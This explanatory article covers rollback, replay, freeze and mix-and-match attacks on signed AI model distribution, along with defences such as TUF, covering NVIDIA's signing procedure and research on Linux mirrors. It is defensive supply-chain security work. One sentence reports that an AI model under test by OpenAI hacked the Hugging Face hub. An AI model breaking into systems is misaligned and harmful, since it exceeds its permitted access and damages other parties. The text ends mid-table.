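# Freshness, recall and rollback attacks on signed AI models

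## What a valid signature leaves unsaid about a model version

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files so that anyone who downloads them can check who published the model and whether the files have changed since. The practice comes from ordinary software, where developers have signed their releases for decades, and models now reach users in much the same way. A developer uploads a model to a model hub (a service such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models), other organisations copy it to their own servers, and the people who run it may never deal with the developer directly. A signature lets them trust the files without having to trust everyone who handled them.

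Developers find faults in their models, publish repairs and sometimes withdraw a version. A version signed last year still passes the same signature check this year, even if its developer now thinks nobody should run it. The check doesn't provide freshness, meaning assurance that the information a user receives about versions is recent. Attackers can exploit that gap, but a user can also get an outdated model by downloading from a server that hasn't been updated.

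### What the signature covers

A released model, or model artifact, is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers produced by training. Others hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. To sign the model, the publisher first computes a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes. The publisher then lists the files and their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.

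*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed manifest for the whole model. With separate signatures, users would have several things to fetch and check, and the files could get out of sync. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the format NVIDIA uses for the models in its NGC Catalog, follows this design. The user's software checks the signature on the manifest and recomputes the digest of every file on disk. Verification fails if any digest differs from the one listed in the manifest.

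In symbols, let *H* be the function that computes digests, *M* the manifest, *s* the signature on it and *k* the publisher's public key. Verification succeeds when

Verify(*k*, *M*, *s*) = true, and *H*(file) = the digest listed in *M*, for every file.

This test uses only information fixed on the day of signing. It doesn't take into account today's date, any later versions, or the publisher's current opinion of the model version. The same files therefore give the same result for as long as the cryptography remains secure, unless the user's software also checks something else, such as an expiry date or a list of revoked certificates. Gutmann (2026) described the consequence for ordinary programs in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list: "Once a binary is signed, it's universally trusted."

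The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is right if users verify the signature, but the distributor can still choose which signed model to send.

### Three versions of one model

Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a model in January. In March the developer learns of a safety flaw, that a simple rewording of a dangerous request gets past the model's refusals, and releases version 2 to fix it. Version 3 follows in May. In June the developer discovers that version 3 was released without one of the required safety tests, withdraws it, and names version 2 the current version again. The developer signed all three versions with the same key, and all three signatures still verify.

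Version 1 is superseded, which means only that a newer version has replaced it. Many superseded models are harmless, and researchers often need them to reproduce earlier results. Version 1 is also unsafe, and a user needs to know both facts.

Version 3 is withdrawn, which means the developer has stopped supplying it to new users. Copies that people downloaded in May still work. To deal with those, the developer would have to recall version 3, which means getting delivered copies returned, disabled or taken out of use. The EU AI Act makes a similar legal distinction between withdrawal and recall. A recall is much harder than a withdrawal when the weights are on other people's machines, and checking signatures does not achieve it.

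Deleting a version's files, the most obvious way to withdraw it, is a poor way to tell users about the withdrawal. *Notary V2*, a working note from the Notary Project, which signs container images (packaged programs ready to run on a server), describes what happens when an artifact is deleted. New users can no longer build on it. Existing users who fetch it again get an error, which may take their service down. Someone who copied it to an internal server beforehand notices nothing and keeps using it. An attacker can also save a copy before the deletion and distribute it elsewhere with its signature intact.

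In June the current version is version 2, but software that picks the highest version number or the most recent signature installs version 3. A rule against ever moving backwards would also fail, because it would keep users of version 3 from returning to version 2, as the developer wants. One solution is to number the announcements separately from the models. *RFC 9124*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes what firmware updates for small devices should contain. It requires an increasing sequence number in each manifest, and devices must reject a manifest whose number is lower than one they already hold. Under such a rule, the developer could reinstate version 2 by signing a new manifest, with a higher sequence number, for the same files.

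### Why a signed model becomes undesirable

A missed test is one of several reasons, most of them equally mundane. Someone may find a weakness after release, as with version 1. The Notary Project gives the same reason for containers, where a publisher discovers a critical vulnerability in something it has already signed. A model might turn out to have memorised private data from its training set, such as names and addresses that the right prompt can extract. Or the weights may be fine but a configuration file contains a mistake, such as a wrong end-of-message marker that makes the model keep generating text past its answer. In each case the developer meant to sign those bytes, but people have since learned something new about them.

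The reasons call for different responses. A faulty configuration file usually needs only a new version. A missed safety test justifies withdrawing the version until somebody runs the test, after which the same files might return unchanged. Recall matters most when a model has memorised private data, because every surviving copy can still leak it.

Users will not all want to react the same way. According to the Notary Project, the operator of an online service may prefer a warning and time to test a replacement over an outage, while a team that builds drivers for secure devices would rather have everything stop. Both first need to hear the publisher's judgement. The Notary Project points out that most users have nobody assigned to watch vulnerability databases, and that the publisher may be in the best position to judge its own artifacts.

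### Replay, rollback, freeze and mix-and-match

Replay is the general technique of taking signed material that was once valid and presenting it again later. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested a small Python library that stores a model file next to a manifest and checks both before loading. Dhekne tried eight kinds of interference. The library rejected a changed file, an unsigned pair substituted for a signed one, and a replacement signed with the wrong key. As Dhekne had predicted, it accepted an older file and manifest that had once been valid. The test used simple Python objects in place of real models, and the library authenticates manifests with a secret key shared by producer and user rather than a public-key signature. The result should still carry over, since a public-key check doesn't take the date into account either. Dhekne lists a trusted record of versions, a counter that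 only rises, timestamps from a trusted authority, and an external transparency mechanism as possible remedies.

A rollback attack uses replay to return a user to an older version. The *Security* page of The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that uses signed, numbered and expiring metadata to detect old or withheld updates, describes an attacker who presents files older than those the user's software has already seen. In the example, a company runs version 2, one of its servers fails, and the replacement server downloads the model again. The attacker supplies version 1, which has a genuine signature, and the company now runs a model whose refusals can be bypassed by a publicly known method.

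Whether an attack is a rollback depends on which versions the user already knew about. When the developer tells users of version 3 to go back to version 2, they move to an older version, but no attack has taken place. A first-time user who receives version 1 has suffered a replay but not, strictly, a rollback, because they had never heard of a newer version. New users are easy targets because they have no earlier version to compare against. An IETF document describes a related case, in which a device has been offline for a long time. An attacker offers it firmware that is newer than its own but older than the latest, and the device accepts it as an update. A user who installed version 1 in January and reconnects in July is in a similar position if an attacker offers the withdrawn version 3.

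In a freeze attack, the attacker returns the same old response each time the user's software checks for updates, without supplying anything older than what the user already has. A user of version 1 never learns of version 2, and a user who downloaded version 3 in May never learns that the developer withdrew it in June. The software reports that everything is up to date. Freezing is the more natural attack on withdrawals, because the user already has the bad version and the attacker only needs to block the withdrawal notice.

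A mix-and-match attack combines pieces that the publisher never offered together. Suppose version 2 of a model fixed a flaw with new weights and a new chat template, the text that wraps each user's message before the model processes it. If the developer signed the two files separately, an attacker could pair version 2's weights with version 1's template, and both would verify. A single signed manifest that lists the digest of every file prevents this, because the old template's digest would not match the one listed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines the common practice of signing only the weights, which leaves templates and metadata open to later changes. It concludes that signing and verifying the whole bundle prevents its attack by construction, though open model hubs rarely do this. Even a complete manifest covers only one artifact, so if a developer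 signs a model and its safety filter as separate products, an attacker can still deliver the current model with last year's filter.

### Who could attack, and what they need

A network intermediary sits between the user and the server, for instance by controlling the user's internet connection. This attacker must be able to answer requests in the server's place, which on an encrypted connection also means defeating or bypassing the encryption. The Update Framework's threat model includes this kind of attacker and accepts that they can always block updates. The framework is meant to ensure that the user's software detects the blocking.

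Users connect willingly to a mirror, a server that redistributes copies of someone else's files, so its operator doesn't need to trick them into connecting. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, a 2008 web page about the programs that install software on Linux and similar systems, explains that a malicious mirror needs only copies of files that the distribution once signed and published. *A Look In the Mirror*, the paper by Cappos, Samuel and colleagues that presents the underlying research, found that a malicious mirror or an intermediary could exploit all ten package managers they studied.

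Someone who breaks into a model hub can serve outdated models to more people than a mirror operator can. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-23332 Detail* describes a similar attack on container images, in which an attacker who controls a registry serves outdated images and users with relaxed settings accept them even though their signatures are no longer valid. In July 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the model hub Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

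An insider may be able to roll users back to an older version without breaking in. Many users request a model by a label such as "latest", and someone at the developer or the hub has permission to decide which version the label points to. If the signed manifest does not cover the label, that person can move it from version 2 to version 1 and the signatures will remain valid. Users can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its digest. But a user who pinned version 1 in January will keep receiving version 1, with its flaw, until someone tells them to switch.

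None of these attackers needs the signing key, because they use only files that the developer signed in good faith. A thief who has the key can sign malicious files as a new version, which is a more serious problem with other remedies. Some users may also want the old version, perhaps because its flaw makes it more compliant. IETF guidance on firmware covers this case and suggests an online check that the device must pass. A person who controls the computer and holds the weights can skip any such check, so freshness checks mostly protect users who want the current version.

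How much these attacks matter is open to dispute. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the widely used signing project Sigstore, calls freeze and rollback attacks a "pretty narrow threat model". The description has some merit, since the attacker needs both a position on the delivery path and an old version worth delivering. For models, such a version is often easy to find, because the notes announcing a fix tend to describe the flaw in earlier versions.

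### Revoking a key and revoking one artifact

Revocation is an authenticated statement that people must no longer trust something, such as a signing key or a particular model version. If a thief steals the developer's signing key, the developer revokes the key, and every signature made after the theft becomes suspect. A flaw in version 1 doesn't compromise the key, and revoking the key would withdraw trust from versions 2 and 3 as well, even though users should move to version 2.

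Existing revocation methods are better suited to stolen keys than to individual artifacts. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the owners of keys, publish signed lists of revoked certificates. The Notary Project notes that these lists cannot revoke a single artifact, and proposes a separate list that would identify each revoked artifact by its digest. The digest is the right identifier because several parties may have signed the same files, and revoking one signature would leave the others valid.

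Some services already offer both kinds. According to AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer*, customers of Amazon's code-signing service can revoke one signature or a whole signing profile. Revoking a profile takes effect from a past date, which the customer can later move earlier but not later. Revocation is irreversible, so if version 3 eventually passes the missed test, the developer cannot restore the revoked signature and has to sign the same files again. Publishers in the Notary Project have a workaround that uses only certificates. According to NVD, they can sign with short-lived certificates and revoke an older one to signal that they no longer approve the artifact. This singles out one version only if each version has its own certificate.

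A trusted timestamp can prove that a signature existed on a given day. This is valuable after a key theft because it separates signatures made before the theft from those made after, but it doesn't show whether a model version is still a good choice. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise treats any claims that a publisher signs along with a model, such as a test score, as evaluated at the time of signing. A signed statement that version 1 scored 90% on a safety test in January may still be true in July but be a poor reason to run version 1 then.

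A revocation is also a signed message, and it works only if it reaches the user. An attacker who can replay an old model can also replay May's revocation list, which is authentic but does not mention version 3. For this reason, the Notary Project calls for its list of revoked artifacts to expire and for the publisher to re-sign it periodically. It also calls for the user's software to distinguish confirmation that an artifact is revoked from a failure to get any answer. It lets the user decide whether to stop or continue when there is no answer.

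## OpenSSF Model Signing in NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA's NGC Catalog is a model hub that offers the company's own models and versions of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, which it says makes NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. The signatures follow OMS, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The commands NVIDIA publishes for checking them do not take the version the user wanted as an input.

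### From files to signature

In an OMS signature, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the manifest pairs each file's path with its digest. For very large files, the publisher's software can compute digests of separate pieces. It then wraps the manifest in three layers:

1. The innermost layer is a statement in the format of in-toto, a project for signed claims about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives a statement four fields: its own type, a subject (the files or other artifacts it concerns), a predicate type, and a predicate, which holds the claim. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the signing library, describes a predicate that identifies every component of the model.
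2. Around the statement goes an envelope, in a format called DSSE. It holds the statement and the signature together, so the publisher doesn't need a separate file for each.
3. The outer layer is a bundle, which adds the verification material. This is a public key, a chain of certificates, or a certificate with details from a public log, depending on how the publisher signed.

The publisher stores the bundle as a separate file next to the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

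Publishers can exclude files from the manifest, and one of Sigstore's code samples excludes the README. If a publisher adds a warning such as "do not use this version" to an unsigned README, an attacker can remove it without invalidating the signature. If the signature does cover the README, the publisher must sign again after adding the warning, and an attacker can still distribute the earlier signed copy, which lacks it.

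### What the verifier compares

For a model signed with a certificate, as NVIDIA's are, verification involves these comparisons:

| Value in the bundle | Compared with | Source of the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA's public certificate | The user downloads it from NVIDIA |
| Signature on the statement | The statement, using the signer's public key | The bundle |
| List of file paths | The files in the model's folder | The user's disk |
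| Digest of each file | A new digest of the same file | The user's software computes it |

Red Hat demonstrated the check by signing IBM's Granite 3.2 model, verifying it, deleting the configuration file and verifying it again. The second verification failed with a signature mismatch. An extra file can also cause a failure, and release 1.1.0 of the software added an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list.

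According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 of the software fixed a serious bug that let the command-line tool report success even after verification had failed. An automated system that relied on the faulty tool could have accepted an altered model.

### NVIDIA's commands for one Llama model

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as its example. The user runs the model through NIM, NVIDIA's line of containers for serving models. Each container supports several profiles, which are configurations for different hardware, and each profile has a 64-character identifier.

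The user first fetches the container labelled "latest" and chooses a profile. A file inside the container, `model_manifest.yaml`, gives the download address for that profile's model. (This file is different from the signed manifest inside the OMS bundle.) In NVIDIA's example, the address ends in the version tag `bf16-tool-calling-fix`.

With that tag, the user downloads the model from NGC and then, with a second command, its signature. A third command fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and saves it as `cert.pem`. The verification command, with the long folder names shortened, is:

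`model_signing verify certificate MODEL_FOLDER --signature SIGNATURE_FILE --certificate_chain cert.pem`

NVIDIA adds one option, which permits symbolic links in the folder. The tool therefore receives a folder, a signature and a certificate. The folder names include the version tag, but only as part of a path on the user's disk. The command has no separate input for the expected version or the oldest acceptable signing date.

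### Why an older version passes

The tag suggests that this version fixed tool calling, the model's ability to request actions from other software. Suppose NVIDIA had earlier signed a version without the fix, and an attacker can answer the user's requests in place of the catalogue. When the user asks for the fixed version, the attacker returns the earlier files and their signature.

Let *F*₁ be the earlier files and *B*₁ their signature bundle, let *F*₂ and *B*₂ be the repaired ones, and let *c* be NVIDIA's certificate. Then

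Check(*F*₁, *B*₁, *c*) = success, and Check(*F*₂, *B*₂, *c*) = success.

The attacker has to replay the earlier signature along with the earlier files, because the files' digests would not match those in the newer signature. But anyone who could download the earlier version from the catalogue could also have saved its signature.

The argument assumes that one certificate covers both versions. NVIDIA's instructions suggest that it does, since they use the same certificate address for Llama and for DashCamNet, an unrelated model, and the address contains no model name or version. If so, a correctly signed copy of the wrong NVIDIA model would also pass verification. A user who asked for Llama would soon notice if they had received DashCamNet, but an older version of Llama would be much harder to notice.

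An attacker who controls the catalogue's responses could also replace the certificate along with the model and sign malicious files with their own key. A user who kept an authentic certificate from an earlier download would detect that substitution, but would still accept the older Llama because NVIDIA signed it.

### Finding out which version is wanted

The user needs a version tag or digest from an authentic and recent source. In NVIDIA's procedure the tag comes from the container, so the user needs a current container. If a company's internal server still offers last year's container as "latest", that container may point to last year's model, whose files, signature and certificate will all match.

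The tags don't help much in spotting an old version. `bf16-tool-calling-fix` has no version number, so software can't use it to determine whether it comes before or after another tag. NVIDIA's DashCamNet example uses `pruned_onnx_v1.0.5`, which does. A general rule against accepting lower version numbers would need more consistent information than these two tags provide.

An NVIDIA screenshot of a Llama 3.1 page on the catalogue's website shows version 2.0, last modified on 14 April 2025, with a badge marking the model as signed. The badge also appears in the version history, where signed older versions can carry it too. A person can compare the entries and choose the newest, but has to trust the website's order and dates.

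A digest identifies a model more precisely than a tag. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a modified copy of the signing software, describes a command that prints a single digest for a whole model. A company could check this digest against its own list of approved models before running the model. This would catch an unexpected older version, provided somebody had removed that version from the list.

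### Version fields and later statements

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts of the format: the files with their digests, an optional section for annotations, and the signature over the manifest. It describes support for annotations as still to come. The details that the working group hopes to add include the model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance information. Red Hat had already described the format as flexible enough to include a version, and NVIDIA gives the version as an example of optional metadata.

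The documents allow a version number, but none of them describes a rule for ordering versions, an expiry date for a model's signature, or a way to revoke an individual model. Sigstore's release notes up to 1.1.1 don't mention any of these three either.

A signed version number would let users who had already installed version 2 configure their software to reject version 1, which would stop a simple rollback. It wouldn't help new users or the victims of a freeze attack, who have never seen a higher number than the one the attacker offers.

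A status field would be worse, because a copy signed as "current" in January would still carry that label in July. The publisher can only announce a change of status in a later message.

*OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, a contributor to the signing project, argues that the model signature should not expand to cover facts that other attestations (signed claims about the model) can express better. Publishers and auditors could then add security scans or audit results as separate attestations after release without invalidating the original signature. Users who depended on a particular attestation could refuse any model that lacked it.

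This works well for favourable claims. If a company requires a passing security scan, an attacker who deletes the scan only causes the model to fail the company's check. But nobody can require a withdrawal notice, because most models don't have one. If an attacker deletes the notice, the model looks as if it was never withdrawn.

The notice could also disappear without an attack. ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* describes a model moving from its developer through a public hub to a company's internal registry, and allows the company's security team to drop some of the original attestations on the way. OpenSSF now plans to combine attestations in one file, but a company with an old copy of that file would still miss later notices. A safer policy would reject any model that lacks a recent statement that its developer still supports it.

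### The Coalition for Secure AI's three levels

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends OMS and describes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt model signing. At the first level, basic artifact integrity, the signature binds the model's contents to its creator's identity. NVIDIA's published procedure provides this. Version 3 from the earlier example would still meet this level after its withdrawal.

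The second level adds signature chaining and lineage, which connect a model to the models and other components that went into it. If a company fine-tunes version 1 and signs the result with a link to the original, investigators can later see that the new model may have inherited a flaw from version 1. But the links only point backwards in time, so the signed record for version 1 can't link to version 2, which didn't exist yet.

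Such links would still be useful in a recall. In a 2026 OpenSSF podcast, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI/ML working group, described feeding these records into GUAC, a tool that maps dependencies between software artifacts. An organisation could then mark a dataset as unfit for production and get a list of the models trained on it. Maruseac presented this as a future goal. It would also depend on someone discovering the problem and marking the dataset.

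The third level adds structured attestations, model provenance and automated policy checks. The Coalition wants each organisation to check signatures against a deployment policy, which may include conditions that the signature doesn't cover, such as a ban on models in the pickle file format. A rule about versions would fit most naturally at this level. A company could forbid version 1 from running, for example, although the paper doesn't propose such a rule. It also sets no rules on expiry, version order or revocation at any of the three levels.

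The Coalition says users can reduce their trust in a publisher who signs false claims. This doesn't fit an ordinary safety fix, where the developer's original claim about the files was true and stays true. Users have reason to trust version 1 less, but a developer who reports the flaw promptly has arguably earned more trust.

### Short-lived certificates, log entries and timestamps

The name of NVIDIA's signature file ends in `.sigstore` because OMS uses Sigstore's bundle format for every signing method, but NVIDIA's commands check a conventional certificate. Maruseac recommends signing through Sigstore itself, which means publishers don't have to protect a long-term private key.

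The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that its certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a short-lived certificate containing the publisher's identity and the provider's name. The publisher signs the model, and Sigstore records the event in Rekor, a public, append-only log. The bundle includes the certificate, a timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry.

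To verify the model, the user supplies the signer identity they expect. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for its Granite models, tells users to check for a specific IBM email address and login provider. This ties the model to IBM, but if IBM signs several versions under the same address, the address alone doesn't show which is current.

The software also checks the date of the signature. Under Sigstore's *Spec*, the timestamp must fall within the certificate's period of validity:

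*t*(certificate starts) ≤ *t*(signature) ≤ *t*(certificate ends).

This condition does not depend on the current date. If it did, every Sigstore signature would stop verifying as soon as its short-lived certificate expired. Like any trusted timestamp, the result is evidence only of when the developer signed.

Publishers can monitor the log for signatures they didn't make, which may reveal that someone has taken over their account. Replaying version 1 wouldn't alert them, because the attacker reuses the January signature and creates no new log entry.

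The public log makes it harder to sign a special model for one victim in secret, but it does not ensure that all users get the same model. Versions 1 and 2 can both have valid log entries, so an attacker can send version 1 to one user while everybody else gets version 2, and every user's check will succeed. This contradicts Google's (2025) argument that the log rules out split-view attacks.

A cautious user might search the log for later signatures from the same developer, but in the earlier example that search would lead them to the withdrawn version 3. Most users won't look at the log. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification among the system's features, and a user who verifies offline has no chance to learn about a newer release.

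Sigstore uses The Update Framework to distribute the keys that its software needs for verification. If Sigstore replaces one of those keys, users' software can obtain the new one. This update mechanism doesn't cover the models that people sign with Sigstore.

Timestamps could help enforce freshness if the developer re-signed the recommended version every week and users rejected signatures more than, say, ten days old. An attacker could then replay an old signature only until it passed that limit. Expiring metadata works similarly. The verification commands from NVIDIA and IBM, however, set no maximum signature age.

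### Adoption and old signatures

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable release on 4 April 2025. The OMS specification followed in June, and version 1.1 in October. In the 2026 podcast, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon and said NVIDIA began signing in April, a month later than the date NVIDIA gives.

NVIDIA dates its first signatures to before the stable release. Maruseac recalled that some early adopters had already used one of the project's test formats, and that version 1.0 caused compatibility problems for them. Version 1.0.1 restored support for verifying these older signatures, reproducing the bugs in the original format. Version 1.1.0 added a warning for some older kinds of verification material and recommended signing again. That warning concerns the signature's format, not whether the model is out of date.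 Publishers understandably want old signatures to keep working, but this also means a software upgrade won't accidentally retire an old model.

NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, whereas Kaggle, a data science platform that also hosts models, has its upload software sign each model as the user uploads it. Kaggle's servers then verify the signature. Users who trust Kaggle can rely on its check, and others can verify the signature themselves. Hugging Face had no comparable signing feature when ralphbean described the proposed workflow, though the OMS project planned to work with the company on one.

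Maruseac also hopes that PyTorch and JAX, two widely used frameworks for running models, will eventually verify a model's signature before loading it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature just before the model goes from disk into memory, which would catch changes made after the download. But an unchanged copy of version 1 would still load unless the framework also had a recent list of versions to reject.

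## Linux package mirrors and The Update Framework

Linux distributions had to deal with outdated but validly signed files long before anyone signed AI models. A distribution such as Debian or Fedora supplies its programs as packages, and a package manager on each computer downloads, installs and updates them. Serving the downloads is expensive, so most distributions rely on mirrors run by outside volunteers. In 2008 Cappos and colleagues tested what a dishonest volunteer could do.

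### Five mirrors under a false name

The researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, gave it a website and an administrator named Jeremy Martin, and rented a server for $200 a month. They applied to run official mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE, and all five accepted. None required more than an email announcing the mirror, according to Samuel and Cappos (2009), in *package managers still vulnerable*. Fedora's registration was automatic, and its users' computers began contacting the mirror within minutes.

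The mirrors served only genuine files, and the researchers tested their attacks on their own machines. The University of Arizona reported that thousands of clients, including military and government computers, contacted the mirrors. The longest log, from the CentOS mirror, covers 13 days.

Some distributions automatically check their mirrors for outdated files. These checks catch careless operators, but a dishonest operator can recognise the checking computer and send it current files while sending everybody else old ones. Fedora let a mirror's operator have all users in a chosen range of internet addresses directed to that mirror, so an attacker could target one country or organisation.

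### Which package managers accepted old files

A package repository holds packages and metadata that gives each package's version, digest and dependencies (the other packages it needs). A small index file lists the digests of the metadata files. Cappos and colleagues call this index "root metadata", a name that TUF uses for something else. The ten package managers they studied differed mainly in which of these files were signed.

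| Package managers | What carries a signature | What an attacker with a mirror could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Nothing | Supply any software at all |
| YUM, urpmi | Each package | Offer any old signed package and attach it to other installations |
| Portage | Each package's metadata, separately | Combine old versions from different dates |
| Stork | One file covering all package metadata | Freeze the list of packages, but not go back to an older list |
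| APT, APT-RPM, YaST | The index | Present the whole repository as it stood on a past date |

These results assume that users turn on whatever signatures their package manager supports. Few did so with Portage or APT-RPM.

YUM and urpmi were the least secure of the package managers that checked anything. Their metadata was unsigned, so an attacker could rewrite it to make every package appear to depend on one old package with a known flaw. A user who installed or updated anything would also receive the flawed package. Against APT or YaST, the attacker had to use metadata from a single past date, and so could exploit only one of two packages that had been vulnerable at different times.

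All ten package managers were open to freeze attacks. Of the seven that could check signatures, only Stork, a research system, compared the date of new metadata with the date of the copy it already had. (Samuel and Cappos later wrote that all package managers were vulnerable to replay and freeze attacks, which is too strong in Stork's case.) APT, APT-RPM and YaST had a date available but never compared it, so their developers could have prevented rollbacks by adding one check. Stopping freeze attacks also requires an expiry date in the metadata.

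Using the CentOS log, the researchers estimated how many computers an attacker could have compromised in those 13 days. They assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 randomly chosen outdated package versions. If the computers had used a package manager with Portage's weaknesses, the attacker could have compromised about 900 of them, roughly a quarter of the figure for the weakest managers. With the weaknesses of APT, YaST or the original Stork, the number was below 500. Overall, they estimated that an attacker could compromise 150 to 1,500 computers a week with a server costing $50 a week.

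The estimates are rough. Most package managers won't replace an installed package with an older one, so replaying old metadata works only on new installations. The log doesn't distinguish new installations from updates, so for Portage, APT and YaST the estimates are upper bounds on the harm from those 25 versions. On the other hand, a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages rather than take them at random. The estimates also ignore protections in particular distributions, such as the separate server that Debian uses for security updates.

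The researchers then added a signed index with an expiry date to Stork. The extra signatures reduced performance by 2% to 5%, and users hardly commented on the change. With both protections, the same analysis predicted no compromised computers. Cappos and colleagues still recommended a second signature on the packages or their metadata, because people sometimes get a single package from elsewhere and need to check it without the repository.

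By early 2009 several distributions had separately started work on fixes for the same problem. YUM could check a signed index, and its developers planned to add a warning about old metadata. Debian and Gentoo were planning fixes, and openSUSE promised protection from replay and freeze attacks in its next release.

### TUF's four roles

Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in late 2009. It built on the mirror research and on Thandy, the updater for the privacy software Tor, and aimed to give any update system the same protections. TUF divides the job of vouching for software among four roles. Each role has its own keys and a threshold, which is the number of those keys that must sign the role's metadata before a client accepts it.

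- The root role signs a list of the keys and thresholds for all four roles. Every client (the software that checks for updates) comes with a trusted copy of this list.
- The targets role signs the sizes and digests of the packages. It can delegate some packages to other people's keys, and those people then sign targets metadata of their own.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version number of every targets metadata file, including the delegated ones.
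- The timestamp role signs a small file that identifies the latest snapshot metadata.

All four kinds of metadata have a version number and an expiry date. The publisher should keep the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected server because an automated process re-signs the timestamp metadata frequently. A thief is more likely to reach the key there, so TUF's designers gave it little authority.

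### An update, step by step

Suppose a publisher distributes imgtool, an image viewer. Version 1.4 has a flaw that lets a malicious image take over the computer. The publisher releases a fix, version 1.5, at 15:00 on 8 June. The timestamp role signs new metadata every day at noon and whenever something changes, and each timestamp file is valid for three days. A laptop that last checked for updates on 1 June checks again at 13:00 on 9 June.

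| Metadata | Laptop's copy | Newest copy |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Version 3, expires 30 September | Version 4, expires 5 June next year |
| Timestamp | Version 210, expires 4 June | Version 219, expires 12 June |
| Snapshot | Version 40, expires 19 June | Version 41, expires 8 July |
| Targets | Version 18, expires 18 August | Version 19, expires 6 September |
| Package listed | imgtool 1.4 | imgtool 1.5 |

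The client works through the files in a fixed order:

1. It records the time, 13:00 on 9 June, and uses it for every expiry check in this update. Metadata that is valid at the start can't expire halfway through a slow download.
2. It has root 3 and asks for root 4, in which the publisher replaced one of the root keys. Enough keys from root 3 must have signed the new file, and so must enough keys from root 4. The version number must be exactly 4. The client saves the file, asks for root 5, finds that there isn't one, and checks that root 4 hasn't expired.
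3. It downloads the timestamp metadata and checks the signature with the key named in root 4. The version number must be higher than 210, and 219 is. The snapshot version that the file mentions, 41, must not be lower than the 40 the client already knows. The file must also be unexpired.
4. It downloads snapshot 41. The digest and version number must match those in the timestamp metadata, and the signature must be valid. No targets file may have a lower version number than in snapshot 40, and none may have disappeared from the list. The client then checks the expiry date.
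5. It downloads targets 19 and checks the digest, if the snapshot lists one, then the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
6. It finds imgtool 1.5 in the targets metadata, downloads no more than the listed number of bytes, and compares the digest. Only then does it hand the package to the package manager.

Suppose an attacker starts answering the laptop's requests on 10 June and sends timestamp 217, which the publisher signed at noon on 8 June, three hours before the release. Timestamp 217 leads to snapshot 40 and imgtool 1.4. The file has a valid signature and does not expire until noon on 11 June, but the client rejects it in step 3, the rollback check, because 217 is lower than 219.

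In the 9 June update, an attacker might instead have sent the genuine timestamp 219 and snapshot 41, followed by the old targets 18. Step 5 would have failed, because snapshot 41 requires targets 19. The same check prevents mix-and-match attacks on delegated packages. If another team signs imgtool's plug-ins, the snapshot also lists the version number of that team's metadata, so the attacker can't combine the new program with last month's plug-ins.

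### How long a freeze can last

If the attacker is already in place on 9 June, the laptop has not yet received timestamp 219. The attacker sends timestamp 217, snapshot 40 and targets 18. The version checks succeed because 217 is higher than 210 and snapshot 40 is no older than the laptop's copy. The timestamp hasn't expired either, so the client treats imgtool 1.4 as the latest version.

The attacker can keep this up until noon on 11 June, when the last timestamp file from before the release expires. Every later timestamp file leads to version 1.5.

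The general limit follows from the expiry check. Let *r* be the time of the release and *V* the period for which each timestamp file is valid. A file that hides the release must date from before it, so it expires no later than *r* + *V*. If the user's clock runs slow by an amount *d*, the client will accept the file for that much longer. A freeze can therefore deceive the client only while

*t* < *r* + *V* + *d*,

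where *t* is the true time. With a clock two hours slow, the laptop would accept timestamp 217 until 14:00 on 11 June. A fast clock makes *d* negative and shortens the freeze, but it can also make the client reject current metadata. TUF's specification leaves computers with badly wrong clocks as an open question. An attacker who can set the clock back can prolong the freeze at will.

The client detects the problem only when it next checks for updates. If it checks once a day, the user may learn of the problem up to a day after the limit has passed.

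Once the laptop has accepted timestamp 217, the attacker can send it again. Under the specification, the client stops without an error if the new timestamp has the same version number as the old one, since this usually means that nothing has changed. This step comes before the expiry check, so a programmer who followed the steps literally could write a client that still reports no error long after timestamp 217 has expired. The specification elsewhere forbids clients from trusting expired files, so a careful client also checks the expiry date of the copy it already has.

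A shorter validity period gives the attacker less time but requires the publisher's signing service to be more reliable. If timestamps are valid for three days, an outage that begins just after a signing can last almost that long before users notice, whereas with one-hour timestamps a short outage would stop updates for everybody. Users also couldn't immediately tell that outage from an attack. The same trade-off would apply to a model hub that used TUF.

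### What a thief could do with each key

The specification contains little detail about the effects of stealing each key, but the checks determine most of these effects. The table covers the case where a thief has enough keys to meet the role's threshold and can also answer the client's requests.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide updates until the snapshot metadata expires |
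| Snapshot | Nothing, if the timestamp metadata lists the snapshot's digest |
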